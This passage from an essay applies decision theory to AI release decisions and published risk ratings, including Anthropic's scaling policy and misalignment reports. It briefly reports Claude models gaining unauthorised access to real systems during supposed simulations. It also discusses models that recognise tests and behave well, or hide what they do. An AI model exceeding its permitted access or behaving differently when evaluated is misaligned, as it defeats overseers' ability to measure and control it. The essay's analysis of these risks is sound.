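A real test can fail the condition, especially if a dangerous model may recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks *p* is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. The mean is 4.33%, so the developer plans to hold the model back. It then runs a test for misbehaviour. The test catches something 10% of the time if *p* is 0.1%, because there is little to catch, and 60% of the time if *p* is 1%. If *p* is 10%, it catches something only 10% of the time, because the most dangerous kind of model usually notices the test and behaves well.

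The test catches the model misbehaving. By Bayes' rule, the chances of the three values become 12%, 72% and 16%, and the mean falls to about 2.3%. The developer should therefore release with safeguards instead of holding. The bad result justifies less caution because it is evidence against the most dangerous possibility as well as the safest one, so it would be a mistake to treat it simply as a sign of higher risk.

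A problem can also arise when the whole distribution does move upwards. Bonanno (1988), in *Can Good News Lead to a More Pessimistic Choice of Action?*, gives the example of a seller who must set a price without knowing how much the buyer would pay. Suppose the most the buyer could pay is £1. At first the seller thinks there is an 82% chance that the buyer would pay no more than about 8p, with the rest spread evenly up to £1. The best price is 50p. The buyer has only a 10% chance of accepting it, but it earns 5p on average, while the best low price earns only 2.5p.

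The seller then gets news that makes higher limits more likely throughout the range. There is now an 80% chance that the buyer's limit lies between nothing and 40p, and a 20% chance that it lies between 40p and £1, with each chance spread evenly over its range. The expected income at 50p rises to about 8.3p. But a price of 25p now has an even chance of success, which gives an expected income of 12.5p, so the seller halves the price even though the news was that the buyer will probably pay more.

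This can't happen in the release example, because there the advantage of the more cautious option grows steadily with *p*. The seller's advantage from charging 50p instead of 25p does not grow steadily with the buyer's limit. It is zero if the limit is below 25p, minus 25p if the limit is between 25p and 50p, and plus 25p above that. Susan Athey's 2002 work on choice under uncertainty covers both cases. When the advantage grows steadily, an upward shift in the distribution is enough to guarantee that the choice doesn't move the wrong way. If the advantage only satisfies single crossing, the guarantee also requires the signal to meet Milgrom's condition. Bonanno proves a result of this kind. The news in the seller example fails the condition because it is most likely when the buyer's limit is in the middle.

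A developer that wants to rely on direction alone should therefore check whether the advantage of caution grows steadily with risk, and whether this test result would have been more likely the higher the risk was.

### The same finding from different starting beliefs

When both answers are yes, the developer knows which way to move but not how far, which depends on what it believed before the finding. The three developers in the following table all start with a mean *p* of about 0.2% and plan an open release. Each then learns for certain that *p* is higher than 0.2%.

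| Belief before the finding | Mean before | Value of *p* after | Best option after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 0.3%, with equal chances | 0.2% | 0.3% | Open release |
| 0.1% (chance 8/9) or 1% (chance 1/9) | 0.2% | 1% | Release with safeguards |
| 0.1% (chance 98%) or 5% (chance 2%) | 0.198% | 5% | Holding |

The finding rules out 0.1% for all three developers and leaves each with one possible value. For the developer in the top row, open release is still worth 7 and release with safeguards 6.4. For the developer in the bottom row, open release would be worth −40 and even release with safeguards −3. All three reason correctly from the same evidence, and none becomes less cautious.

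An outsider who knew only that each developer had estimated the risk at 0.2% could not have predicted these responses. The finding rules out everything except the part of each developer's distribution above 0.2%, and the mean does not show how beliefs were spread there. Since the three means are nearly the same, a developer that saw less chance of *p* being above 0.2% must have expected *p* to be further above it in that case. The developer in the bottom row thought there was only a 2% chance of learning that *p* was higher, and it has to change its plan the most.

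A developer can deal with this by writing down, before the test, how far off its estimate might be and why. If it mainly worries that testers used a slightly weak harness, it may expect a modest error. If it worries about an unnoticed failure, such as filters that had not run for months, it should allow for a much larger error. Stating these assumptions in advance makes it harder to choose them later to suit the decision.

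The response also depends on how reliable the finding is. Suppose the test gives the result "higher than 0.2%" in 90% of cases when that is true and in 10% of cases when it is false. After that result, the developer in the bottom row should raise its probability of a 5% risk from 2% to about 16%. Its mean for *p* becomes about 0.86%, so its best option is to release with safeguards instead of holding. The other two developers, with means of 0.28% and about 0.58%, would make the same choices as before. A small rate of sign errors matters most to the developer that had thought a high risk very unlikely, because many of the "higher" results it might get would be false alarms.

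### When holding leaves the field to less careful rivals

All of this assumes that holding the model is the most cautious option. It may not be if less careful rivals win the developer's customers as a result. Suppose these rivals cause extra harm of 300*p*. Holding is then worth −300*p* instead of 0.

Release with safeguards, at 7 − 200*p*, now beats holding by 7 + 100*p*, which is 12 when *p* is 5% and 17 when *p* is 10%. Because this gap grows with the risk, the options no longer have increasing differences in the order given above. They would if the developer ranked them from most to least harm for a given *p*: open release (1000), holding (300), release with safeguards (200). The theorem still works with that order, but release with safeguards is now the safest option, even though holding looks more restrained.

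Anthropic makes an argument of this kind in the 2026 version of its safety policy. It argues that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others continued without them, the world could become more dangerous. The least careful companies would then set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. Its earlier policy had implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

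This argument works only if release would prevent some of the harm that rivals would otherwise cause. If rivals would cause 300*p* of harm whatever the developer did, that harm would count equally against all three options, so it could not make holding worse than release and the switching points would stay where they were. If release would prevent some of the harm, what the developer should do depends on how the harm left by holding compares with the 200*p* from a safeguarded release.

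| Harm left by holding | When holding beats release with safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 3.5% |
| 100*p* | Above 7% |
| 150*p* | Above 14% |
| 200*p* | Never |
| 300*p* | Never, and holding falls further behind as *p* rises |

The 100*p* row could describe a case where half the harm from a safeguarded release would happen anyway, because attackers would turn to a rival's model. Anthropic's policy calls this kind of reasoning a *marginal risk analysis*, meaning an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. In this row, higher risk still favours caution, but holding becomes the best option only at a higher *p*. The 300*p* row requires the much stronger claim that holding does more harm than release.

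Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, defends a similar claim. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He expects a pause today would make Anthropic look over-alarmist and would probably help its competitors raise money and recruit. He does not name the companies or estimate how much harm would follow, so his claim about rivals is itself directional.

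Others think the argument leaves out some of the ways competing affects risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's interest whatever its rival does, partly because racing makes the rival more likely to race too. In the release example, suppose that a safeguarded release pushes rivals to hurry, adding another 200*p* of harm. The release would then be worth 7 − 400*p*, and holding would be better when *p* is above 7%, even though holding leaves 300*p* of harm. A commenter on Karnofsky's post points out that a careful developer that keeps up with a careless one may stop being careful. If keeping up weakened the safeguards so much that an incident did 350 in harm instead of 200, holding would be better when *p* is above 14%.

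Rivals may also respond to the risk itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety methods improve at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm moves beyond what those methods can handle, both firms face a shared chance of disaster that grows with the gap. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can be stable, and when the risk is high enough, only pacing is. Higher risk therefore again leads to more caution, because it gives both firms a reason to slow down. In the model, pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities.

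*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a less reassuring pattern in a related model. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. The release example follows the same pattern if holding is worth 0 when rivals also hold and −300*p* when they do not. At a *p* of 5%, release with safeguards is worth −3. Holding is better if rivals will hold, but release is better if they won't, because holding alone would be worth −15. Knowing that *p* is above 3.5% therefore doesn't settle the choice unless the developer also knows what its rivals will do. These models show how the incentives could work but do not measure how any actual company would respond.

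Critics of the rival argument object that it can excuse any release. In the example, if holding leaves at least 200*p* of harm, no test result can make holding the best option. Even if an incident were certain, release with safeguards would be worth −193 and holding −200 or less. Test results therefore can't change the decision of a developer that reasons this way, any more than they can for one that always holds. The developer also makes its own estimate of the harm left by holding, and that estimate concerns competitors it has a commercial reason to keep up with.

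*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened its policy's exception for rivals. The original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed it when any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund argue that retaining a promise to pause alongside such an exception would have given the company a "perverse incentive" to argue that its own addition to the risk was small. They think it better for Anthropic to be open about its reasoning than to leave a promise in its policy that it would not honour. But they also warn that a report that finds the risk unacceptable and still justifies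 release will alarm people less than a pause would.

The 2026 policy limits the argument in some situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it commits to delaying as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it commits to matching or exceeding their protections. Zvi's commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that these commitments leave out the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has weaker safety measures. In that situation, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing.

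Karnofsky denies that Anthropic intends to go ahead regardless of risk, and says a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances. When the new policy came out in February 2026, he thought Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to proceed, the policy requires it to disclose how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the analysis plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules let reviewers criticize the assumption about rivals, but they do not require Anthropic to estimate how much harm a pause would fail to prevent or would cause. Without at least a range for that harm, a reviewer cannot tell which row of the table Anthropic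 thinks applies.

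## Deciding from probability rankings and verbal risk ratings

A developer that can't estimate how likely each outcome is may still be able to rank the outcomes by likelihood. It may be confident that a year without an incident is more likely than a year with a minor one, and that a minor incident is more likely than a severe one. This ranking contains no magnitudes, and a directional finding can change it directly by showing that one outcome is more likely than another. Decision theorists have worked out how far a ranking can determine a decision. AI developers more often publish verbal ratings, such as "low" and "very low", which are also ordered but are harder to calculate with.

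### Comparative probability

*Comparative probability* is the study of judgements of the form "A is more likely than B". In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a few rules for such judgements. A person should be able to compare any two events. If she thinks A is more likely than B and B is more likely than C, she should think A is more likely than C. No event should be less likely than an impossible one. Finally, if A is more likely than B, then "A or C" should be more likely than "B or C", provided that C can't happen together with A or B. For example, if a model's first serious failure is more likely to occur in a hospital than in a bank, it should also be more likely to occur in "a hospital or a school" than in "a bank or a school".

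It seems natural that anyone who follows these rules must be ranking events in line with some set of numerical probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed otherwise in *Intuitive Probability on Finite Sets* (1959). Suppose that exactly one of five outcomes, A to E, will occur, and that someone makes these four judgements:

- D is less likely than "A or C"
- "B or C" is less likely than "A or D"
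- "A or E" is less likely than "C or D"
- "A, C or D" is less likely than "B or E"

In the list, A, C and D each appear twice before the words "less likely", and B and E each appear once. The counts after those words are the same. So the probabilities on the two sides must add up to the same total across the list, yet each judgement requires its first side to be smaller. No probabilities can fit all the judgements, even though the person can rank all the other combinations without breaking any of de Finetti's rules. This can happen only when there are at least five outcomes.

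A developer could run into this problem if several teams compared different groups of threats and someone merged their answers. A computer can check the merged list by looking for probabilities that satisfy every comparison. A ranking of single outcomes never has this problem, and the method below needs only such a ranking.

### Finding the best and worst expected value

To use a ranking in the release example, we need more than one kind of incident. In this version, each option has an invented value for a year with no incident, a year with a minor incident and a year with a severe incident.

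| Option | No incident | Minor incident | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 10 | −2 | −60 |
| Release with safeguards | 7 | 4 | −10 |
| Holding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer knows only that "no incident" is at least as likely as "minor", and "minor" at least as likely as "severe". Peter Fishburn's *Decision and Value Theory* (1964) shows how to find the highest and lowest expected values that such a ranking allows, and Kmietowicz and Pearman developed the approach in *Decision Theory and Incomplete Knowledge* (1981). The developer lists an option's values from the most likely outcome to the least likely, then averages the first value, the first two, the first three, and so on. The largest and smallest of these averages are the highest and lowest possible expected values.

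- open release: 10, then (10 − 2)/2 = 4, then (10 − 2 − 60)/3 = −17.3
- release with safeguards: 7, then (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5, then (7 + 4 − 10)/3 = 0.33
- holding: 0 throughout

The method works because any probabilities that fit the ranking are a mixture of three simple cases: certainty of the most likely outcome, an even split between the two most likely, and an even split among all three. For example, probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% are a mixture of these cases with weights of 82%, 12% and 6%. The expected value of release with safeguards is then 0.82 × 7 + 0.12 × 5.5 + 0.06 × 0.33, or 6.42, the same as multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. Since the expected value is always a weighted average of the running averages (here 7, 5.5 and 0.33), it can't fall outside their range.

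Release with safeguards is therefore worth at least 0.33 for any probabilities that follow the ranking. Holding is worth 0, so release with safeguards is the better option under all of those probabilities.

When both options have values that vary, it is easier to subtract one from the other for each outcome and keep a running sum of the differences. If no running sum is negative and at least one is positive, the option dominates. Safeguards minus holding gives running sums of 7, 11 and 1. Safeguards minus open release gives −3, 3 and 53. The negative sum means that open release is better if an incident is very unlikely, and the positive ones mean that safeguards are better if the outcomes are closer to equally likely. The ranking eliminates holding but can't choose between the two kinds of release. (First-order stochastic dominance is a mirror image of this test. It can compare options when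 we know the probabilities but only the order of the values.)

Now suppose a test shows that a severe incident is at least as likely as a minor one, perhaps because anyone able to get past the filters could also do serious damage. The order becomes "no incident", "severe", "minor", and the running sums for safeguards minus holding become 7, −3 and 1. Because one sum is negative, release with safeguards no longer dominates holding. If "no incident" and "severe" each had a probability of 50%, release with safeguards would be worth −1.5 and holding would be better.

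After this finding, the developer can no longer rule out holding from the ranking alone, though the finding doesn't show that holding is the best option. Even a rough magnitude can be enough to rule it out again, because safeguards beat holding if "no incident" is at least 18 percentage points more likely than "severe".

A finding about the ranking is also more useful when the developer has other information, such as the overall chance of an incident. Suppose past records show a 10% yearly chance of an incident of any kind. Safeguards are then better than open release if the chance of a severe incident is above about 4.8%. Under the original ranking, that chance is at most 5%, so open release is better for almost all possible values. If the finding reverses the ranking, the chance is at least 5%, so safeguards are always better than both alternatives and the developer can choose without measuring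 the probability of a severe incident.

### Rankings and rare disasters

The ranking of three outcomes allows the least likely one a probability of up to a third, which is far too high for most disasters, and the running averages include that possibility. In the original release example, which has only "severe incident" and "no incident", release with safeguards is worth 7 in a year without an incident and −193 in a year with one. The running averages are 7 and −93, so knowing that an incident is the less likely outcome tells the developer almost nothing. The three-outcome version gives a clear answer only because its severe incident does much less harm.

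The developer can put bounds on *p* by comparing a severe incident with events of known probability. If it judges the incident less likely than drawing one particular ball from an urn of 100, then *p* is below 1% and it can rule out holding. If it also judges the incident more likely than drawing one particular ball from an urn of 200, then *p* is above 0.5% and it can rule out open release. De Finetti, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, recovered numerical probabilities from comparisons by using very fine divisions into equally likely events.

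Comparing a model's risk with the probability of a given draw from an urn only helps if the developer has evidence for the comparison. A test showing that a new model is riskier than the last one doesn't show how either model's risk compares with that probability.

### Weights that come from the ranking

A developer that wants a single answer can fill in the missing probabilities by convention, most simply by giving every outcome the same weight. Release with safeguards is then worth 0.33, holding 0 and open release −17.3, so the developer chooses release with safeguards. But equal weights ignore the probability ranking, so a finding that reversed the ranking would not change the calculation.

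*Rank-order-centroid* weights do use the ranking. They are the average of every set of probabilities that fits it, with each set counted equally. For three outcomes they come to 61%, 28% and 11%. Open release is then worth −1.1 and release with safeguards 4.3. If a test shows that "severe" is more likely than "minor", those two outcomes swap weights, and the values fall to −10.8 and 1.9. The finding changes the values, although here the choice stays the same.

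Barron and Barrett tested weights of this kind in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996). Their weights represented the importance of an option's different features, but the mathematics is the same. In their simulations, centroid weights picked the best option more often than equal weights did. But they drew the true weights at random, with every set that fitted the ranking equally likely, and the centroid formula is based on the same assumption. Nobody has shown that the probabilities of AI incidents are distributed this way.

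The main objection is that the result depends on how the developer divides up the outcomes. A severe incident has an 11% chance only because it ranks third of three. Suppose the developer splits "no incident" into three outcomes, with sales above, near or below forecast, and each is still more likely than a minor incident. Each option is worth the same as before with no incident, a minor one or a severe one. But the list now has five outcomes, so the chance of a severe incident falls from 11% to 4%. Open release becomes worth 6.12 and release with safeguards 6.05, so the best option changes although the developer has learned nothing about the model.

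These conventions are sound if the developer states them. Even then, it would be unwise to release a model based on a figure like the 11% without checking whether another reasonable way of listing the outcomes gives the same answer.

### Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk

Anthropic has published ratings of misalignment risk several times, so readers can compare their wording over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models the company had deployed as of that summer. The February 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6. The assessment of Mythos Preview followed in April, and a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June. The August 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2.

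| Date | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Low |

Anthropic changed its definition of the risk after February. In February it called the risk "sabotage" and included harm from a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April and August it excluded "honest mistakes". Counting fewer kinds of harm should lower a rating if nothing else changes, so the new definition can't explain why the rating rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. But because the definition changed, the difference between those ratings would not measure the change in risk even if both ratings had exact meanings.

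The April rating also depended on a magnitude that Anthropic didn't publish. Suppose Mythos Preview, being better aligned, made half as many harmful attempts as its predecessor. The overall risk would be higher only if those attempts succeeded more than twice as often. Anthropic may well have been right that the risk rose, but someone had to judge that the model's greater ability and autonomy outweighed its better behaviour.

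Elsewhere in the April document, however, Anthropic gave an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase". This increase is relative, so its importance depends on the starting probability. In the release example, a 50% increase from 0.2% brings *p* to 0.3%, and open release is still best. The same increase from 3% brings *p* to 4.5%, and the developer should hold the model.

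Verbal risk ratings can be so similar that even the company assigning them mixes them up. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" given in the body. Two months later, the official rating became "low".

The new rating reflected greater uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the August change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations.

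More uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a rating. Suppose a developer was sure that *p* was 0.1%. After an incident, it still thinks *p* is probably 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that it is 5%. The mean rises to 0.59%, and the developer should add safeguards. Uncertainty about a small risk tends to raise the mean because the risk can be much higher than expected but only slightly lower.

Someone who reads only the word "low" can't tell whether Anthropic now expects more harm or is just less sure. Anthropic could have stated both separately, as it had in February, when it rated the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

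Two parties can also give a risk the same verbal rating while disagreeing about something important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Multiplying and adding ratings

In the August report, Anthropic broke misalignment risk into parts and rated many of them in words. According to Zvi, the company defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its protections fail to prevent. Most of the analysis concerns misalignment that nobody intended. Anthropic divides this into known misalignment, unknown severe misalignment that appears across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). The risk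 from each is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that gets past the protections.

| Kind of misalignment | Rating of its occurrence or harm | Rating of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |
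| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely to be mitigated |
| Deliberately engineered | Risk is low | Not rated separately |

Anthropic did not give numerical meanings to "very low", "low" and "medium", and Zvi notes that no strict definition separates them. Suppose "low" meant anything from 1% to 10%, with harm expressed as a share of the worst catastrophe the company considers. Multiplying three "low" factors would then give a result between 0.0001% and 0.1%, a 1,000-fold range, even though each factor varies only 10-fold.

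If the errors are independent, the extremes are less likely than the middle. If each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, the middle 95% of the products span a factor of about 87. But the errors may well share a cause, such as a mistaken belief about what the model can hide, and then all three factors could be near the top of their ranges.

A thousandfold range may still be narrow enough to act on. If we treat the product as *p* in the release example, every value up to 0.1% favours open release. But suppose the protections are only "somewhat likely" to work, and that means 10% to 50% of the harm gets through. The product is then between 0.001% and 0.5%. That range includes 0.375%, so the developer can't tell whether to add safeguards.

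The total risk is at least as large as its largest part, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the total can't be "very low". Zvi makes this objection to Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still supported the old rating, and is inclined to call the overall risk "medium". Several "low" risks can also add up to a total that is higher than "low". If "low" means 1% to 10%, four risks of 3% are each "low", but they add up to 12%, which is above that range.

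Verbal ratings also make it hard to follow how several pieces of evidence combine. Anthropic's claim that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four arguments whose individual conclusions are "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". The overall conclusion is stronger than any of these, which can be legitimate. If four independent checks would each miss a problem 20% of the time, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time, but that figure would still be 20% if they all miss the same problems.

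Many of Anthropic's arguments assume that its models are unlikely to be very good at hiding what they are doing. Zvi reports that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. To judge whether the four arguments together support the rating "very unlikely", a reader would need to know how much they depend on this assumption.

### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid with categories of probability along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour. Governments and companies in many industries use these grids to decide which hazards to deal with first.

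In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox analyzed risk matrices mathematically and found that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller risk higher. Suppose "low" probability means below 10%, "medium" means 10% to 50%, and "moderate" harm means a loss of 100 to 1,000 units. A 9% chance of losing 900 units is an expected loss of 81, while an 11% chance of losing 150 is an expected loss of only 16.5. Both harms are moderate, but the second risk gets the higher rating because its probability is medium.

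Cox also showed that when more probable hazards tend to be less severe, the ratings can be "worse than useless", meaning that they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI risks probably follow this pattern, since small failures happen every day and nobody has yet seen a catastrophe. A matrix can still separate hazards that are both rare and minor from those that are both common and severe, and Cox's result doesn't imply that every matrix does worse than chance.

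Anthropic's February ratings use words without a grid, but they raise a similar difficulty. The company rated the risk from known kinds of biological and chemical weapon as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new kinds as "low", and it described the possible damage from the new kinds as far beyond that of COVID-19. If the ratings describe only probability, the difference in expected harm is much larger than it appears. If they already include severity, the new weapons might be the less probable threat. A company deciding where to spend additional safety funding would want to know which meaning was intended.

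### How people read probability words

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's main intelligence estimates, recounted that a 1951 estimate had described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent had taken this to mean about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

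Official definitions only partly prevent people from misreading verbal risk ratings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probabilities sentences from the panel's reports were meant to convey. Even with the definitions available, the volunteers gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers were more accurate when the sentence included the numerical range beside the word.

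Definitions also differ between institutions. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities from 5% to 20%. If *p* in the release example is "very unlikely" on that scale, the developer should hold the model, because the whole range is above 3.5%. On the climate panel's scale, any of the three options could be best.

Phrases that suggest similar probabilities can lead to different decisions. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a new migraine treatment to volunteers and asked whether a friend should try it. About nine in ten said yes when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when told its helpfulness was "quite uncertain". Other people judged the two phrases to mean roughly the same probability. "Some possibility" draws attention to the chance of success, while "quite uncertain" draws attention to the chance of failure.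 The rating "very low but not negligible" does both, so it may reassure some readers and worry others.

### The case for words

The usual defence of verbal ratings is that a number would look more precise than the evidence is. If an evaluation shows only that a risk is small but the company publishes a figure of 0.7%, people may multiply that figure, compare it with others and hold the company to it. David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten, psychologists who studied probability words, argued that a statement should be as precise as the knowledge behind it, which would make a verbal rating an honest way to report vague evidence.

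Evidence from forecasting suggests that people lose useful information when they replace numerical probabilities with verbal ratings. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories, like those behind probability words, made them less accurate, with the largest losses among the best forecasters. People who think they can't tell 10% from 20% may be able to. But these forecasters could learn from their mistakes because events soon settled their questions, and nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

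A wide range is also an honest way to report vague evidence, so the choice isn't only between a vague word and a precise number. Anthropic published figures for new biological weapons in August, even though its high and low estimates were far apart. Doing the same for misalignment would presumably be harder, because there are no past cases to count. Readers would still learn more from a range of 0.01% to 5% than from "low", because they could see which decisions the range left open.

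Verbal ratings work best when each one corresponds to an action. In the release example, a developer could define "very low" as below 0.375%, "low" as 0.375% to 3.5%, and "high" as above 3.5%. The developer could then choose an option from the rating alone, because a more exact figure would not change the choice. These definitions would suit only this decision, since different benefits or damages would change the thresholds.

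### When small increases accumulate

Suppose a developer tests ten new models in a row and finds each time that the risk is "slightly higher" than for the model before. The developer then knows only that the tenth model is riskier than the one that preceded all ten. The ten slight increases could add up to a large increase or a small one.

If the starting risk is 0.2%, the result depends heavily on what "slightly" means.

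| Increase each time | Risk after ten increases | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33% | Open release |
| 20% | 1.24% | Release with safeguards |
| 35% | 4.02% | Holding |

All of these increases are smaller than 50%, which Anthropic gave as an example of a very large increase. Someone comparing each model only with the previous one might reasonably call any of them slight.

Verbal ratings are harder to combine when some changes lower the risk, because "slightly higher" and "slightly lower" don't necessarily cancel out. If a new model is slightly more capable of causing harm and the company then slightly improves its monitoring, nobody can tell from those two findings whether the risk has risen or fallen overall.

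A broad rating can hide a gradual rise in risk. The rating of misalignment risk stayed at "very low" from October 2025 to June 2026, even though Anthropic found in April that the risk was higher than for earlier models. If nobody records increases within a category, the risk can rise several times without anyone reconsidering the decision that the original rating supported.

In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the last one contains five cubes. Similarly, a developer could truthfully report that each model was about as risky as its predecessor, even if the risk became several times as high over a series of models.

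An upper limit on each increase would help, even if the exact sizes were unknown. If the developer could show that no model was more than 10% riskier than the last, ten increases would multiply the risk by at most 2.6. A risk that started at 0.2% could then be no higher than 0.52%. That would rule out holding, but the developer would still need to know whether the risk had passed 0.375% to choose between open release and safeguards.

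## Worst-case and regret rules when only a range is known

Suppose the developer in the release example learns from a test that *p* is above 0.2%, and believes for other reasons that *p* is below 5%. The developer then has a range, but no grounds for calling one value in it more likely than another. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. All of them depend on the 5% figure, which did not come from the test.

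### Belief as a set of probabilities

Standard probability theory represents a person's confidence that something will happen as a single number. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley argued that weak evidence doesn't justify so much precision, and that a person with only weak evidence should hold a set of probabilities instead. Theories of this kind are called *imprecise probability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee whose members each have a precise probability and may disagree.

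In the release example, the committee has a member for each value of *p* between 0.2% and 5%. A fully reliable directional finding removes the members at one end. If the committee had originally covered 0.05% to 5%, learning that *p* was above 0.2% would remove the members below 0.2% and leave the upper end at 5%.

Levi would limit the developer to *E-admissible* options, which have the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. All three options pass, because both switching points, 0.375% and 3.5%, lie inside the range. If the range were 0.5% to 3%, only release with safeguards would pass.

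Under Walley's test, *maximality*, an option is maximal if no other single option beats it under every probability in the set. Every E-admissible option is maximal, and so are some others. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 for tails and nothing for heads, another pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. The third bet is never the best, because one of the other two is always worth at least 2.4 on average, so it is not E-admissible. But neither of them beats it across the whole range, so it is maximal.

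Both tests are sound once the developer has stated its range. In the release example, though, they don't eliminate any options, so the developer needs a rule that picks one.

### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed *maximin* in the 1940s. The developer finds the worst possible outcome of each option, then chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In its original form, the rule does not use probabilities. A severe incident would leave open release worth −990 and release with safeguards worth −193, so the developer would hold the model no matter how small *p* was.

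In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out a milder version, which compares options by their worst *expected* value across a set of probabilities. For *p* between 0.2% and 5%, the worst expected values are −40 for open release, −3 for release with safeguards and 0 for holding, so the developer should still hold the model. If it knew that *p* was at most 1%, the values would be 0, 5 and 0, and it should release with safeguards.

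This version explains a pattern of choices that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of odds fits both. Maximin allows both choices because it compares the lowest possible chance of winning each bet. That chance is one third for red and zero for blue, and two thirds for "blue or yellow" and one third for "red or yellow". That people often choose this way suggests that an aversion to unknown odds is more than a mistake in arithmetic, though it doesn't prove that a company should choose the same way.

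### Minimax regret

Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage independently proposed a different rule around 1950. The *regret* of an option is how much less value it produces than the best option would have. Under *minimax regret*, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if *p* is 0.2% | Regret if *p* is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 40 | 40 |
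| Release with safeguards | 1.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Holding | 8 | 0 | 8 |

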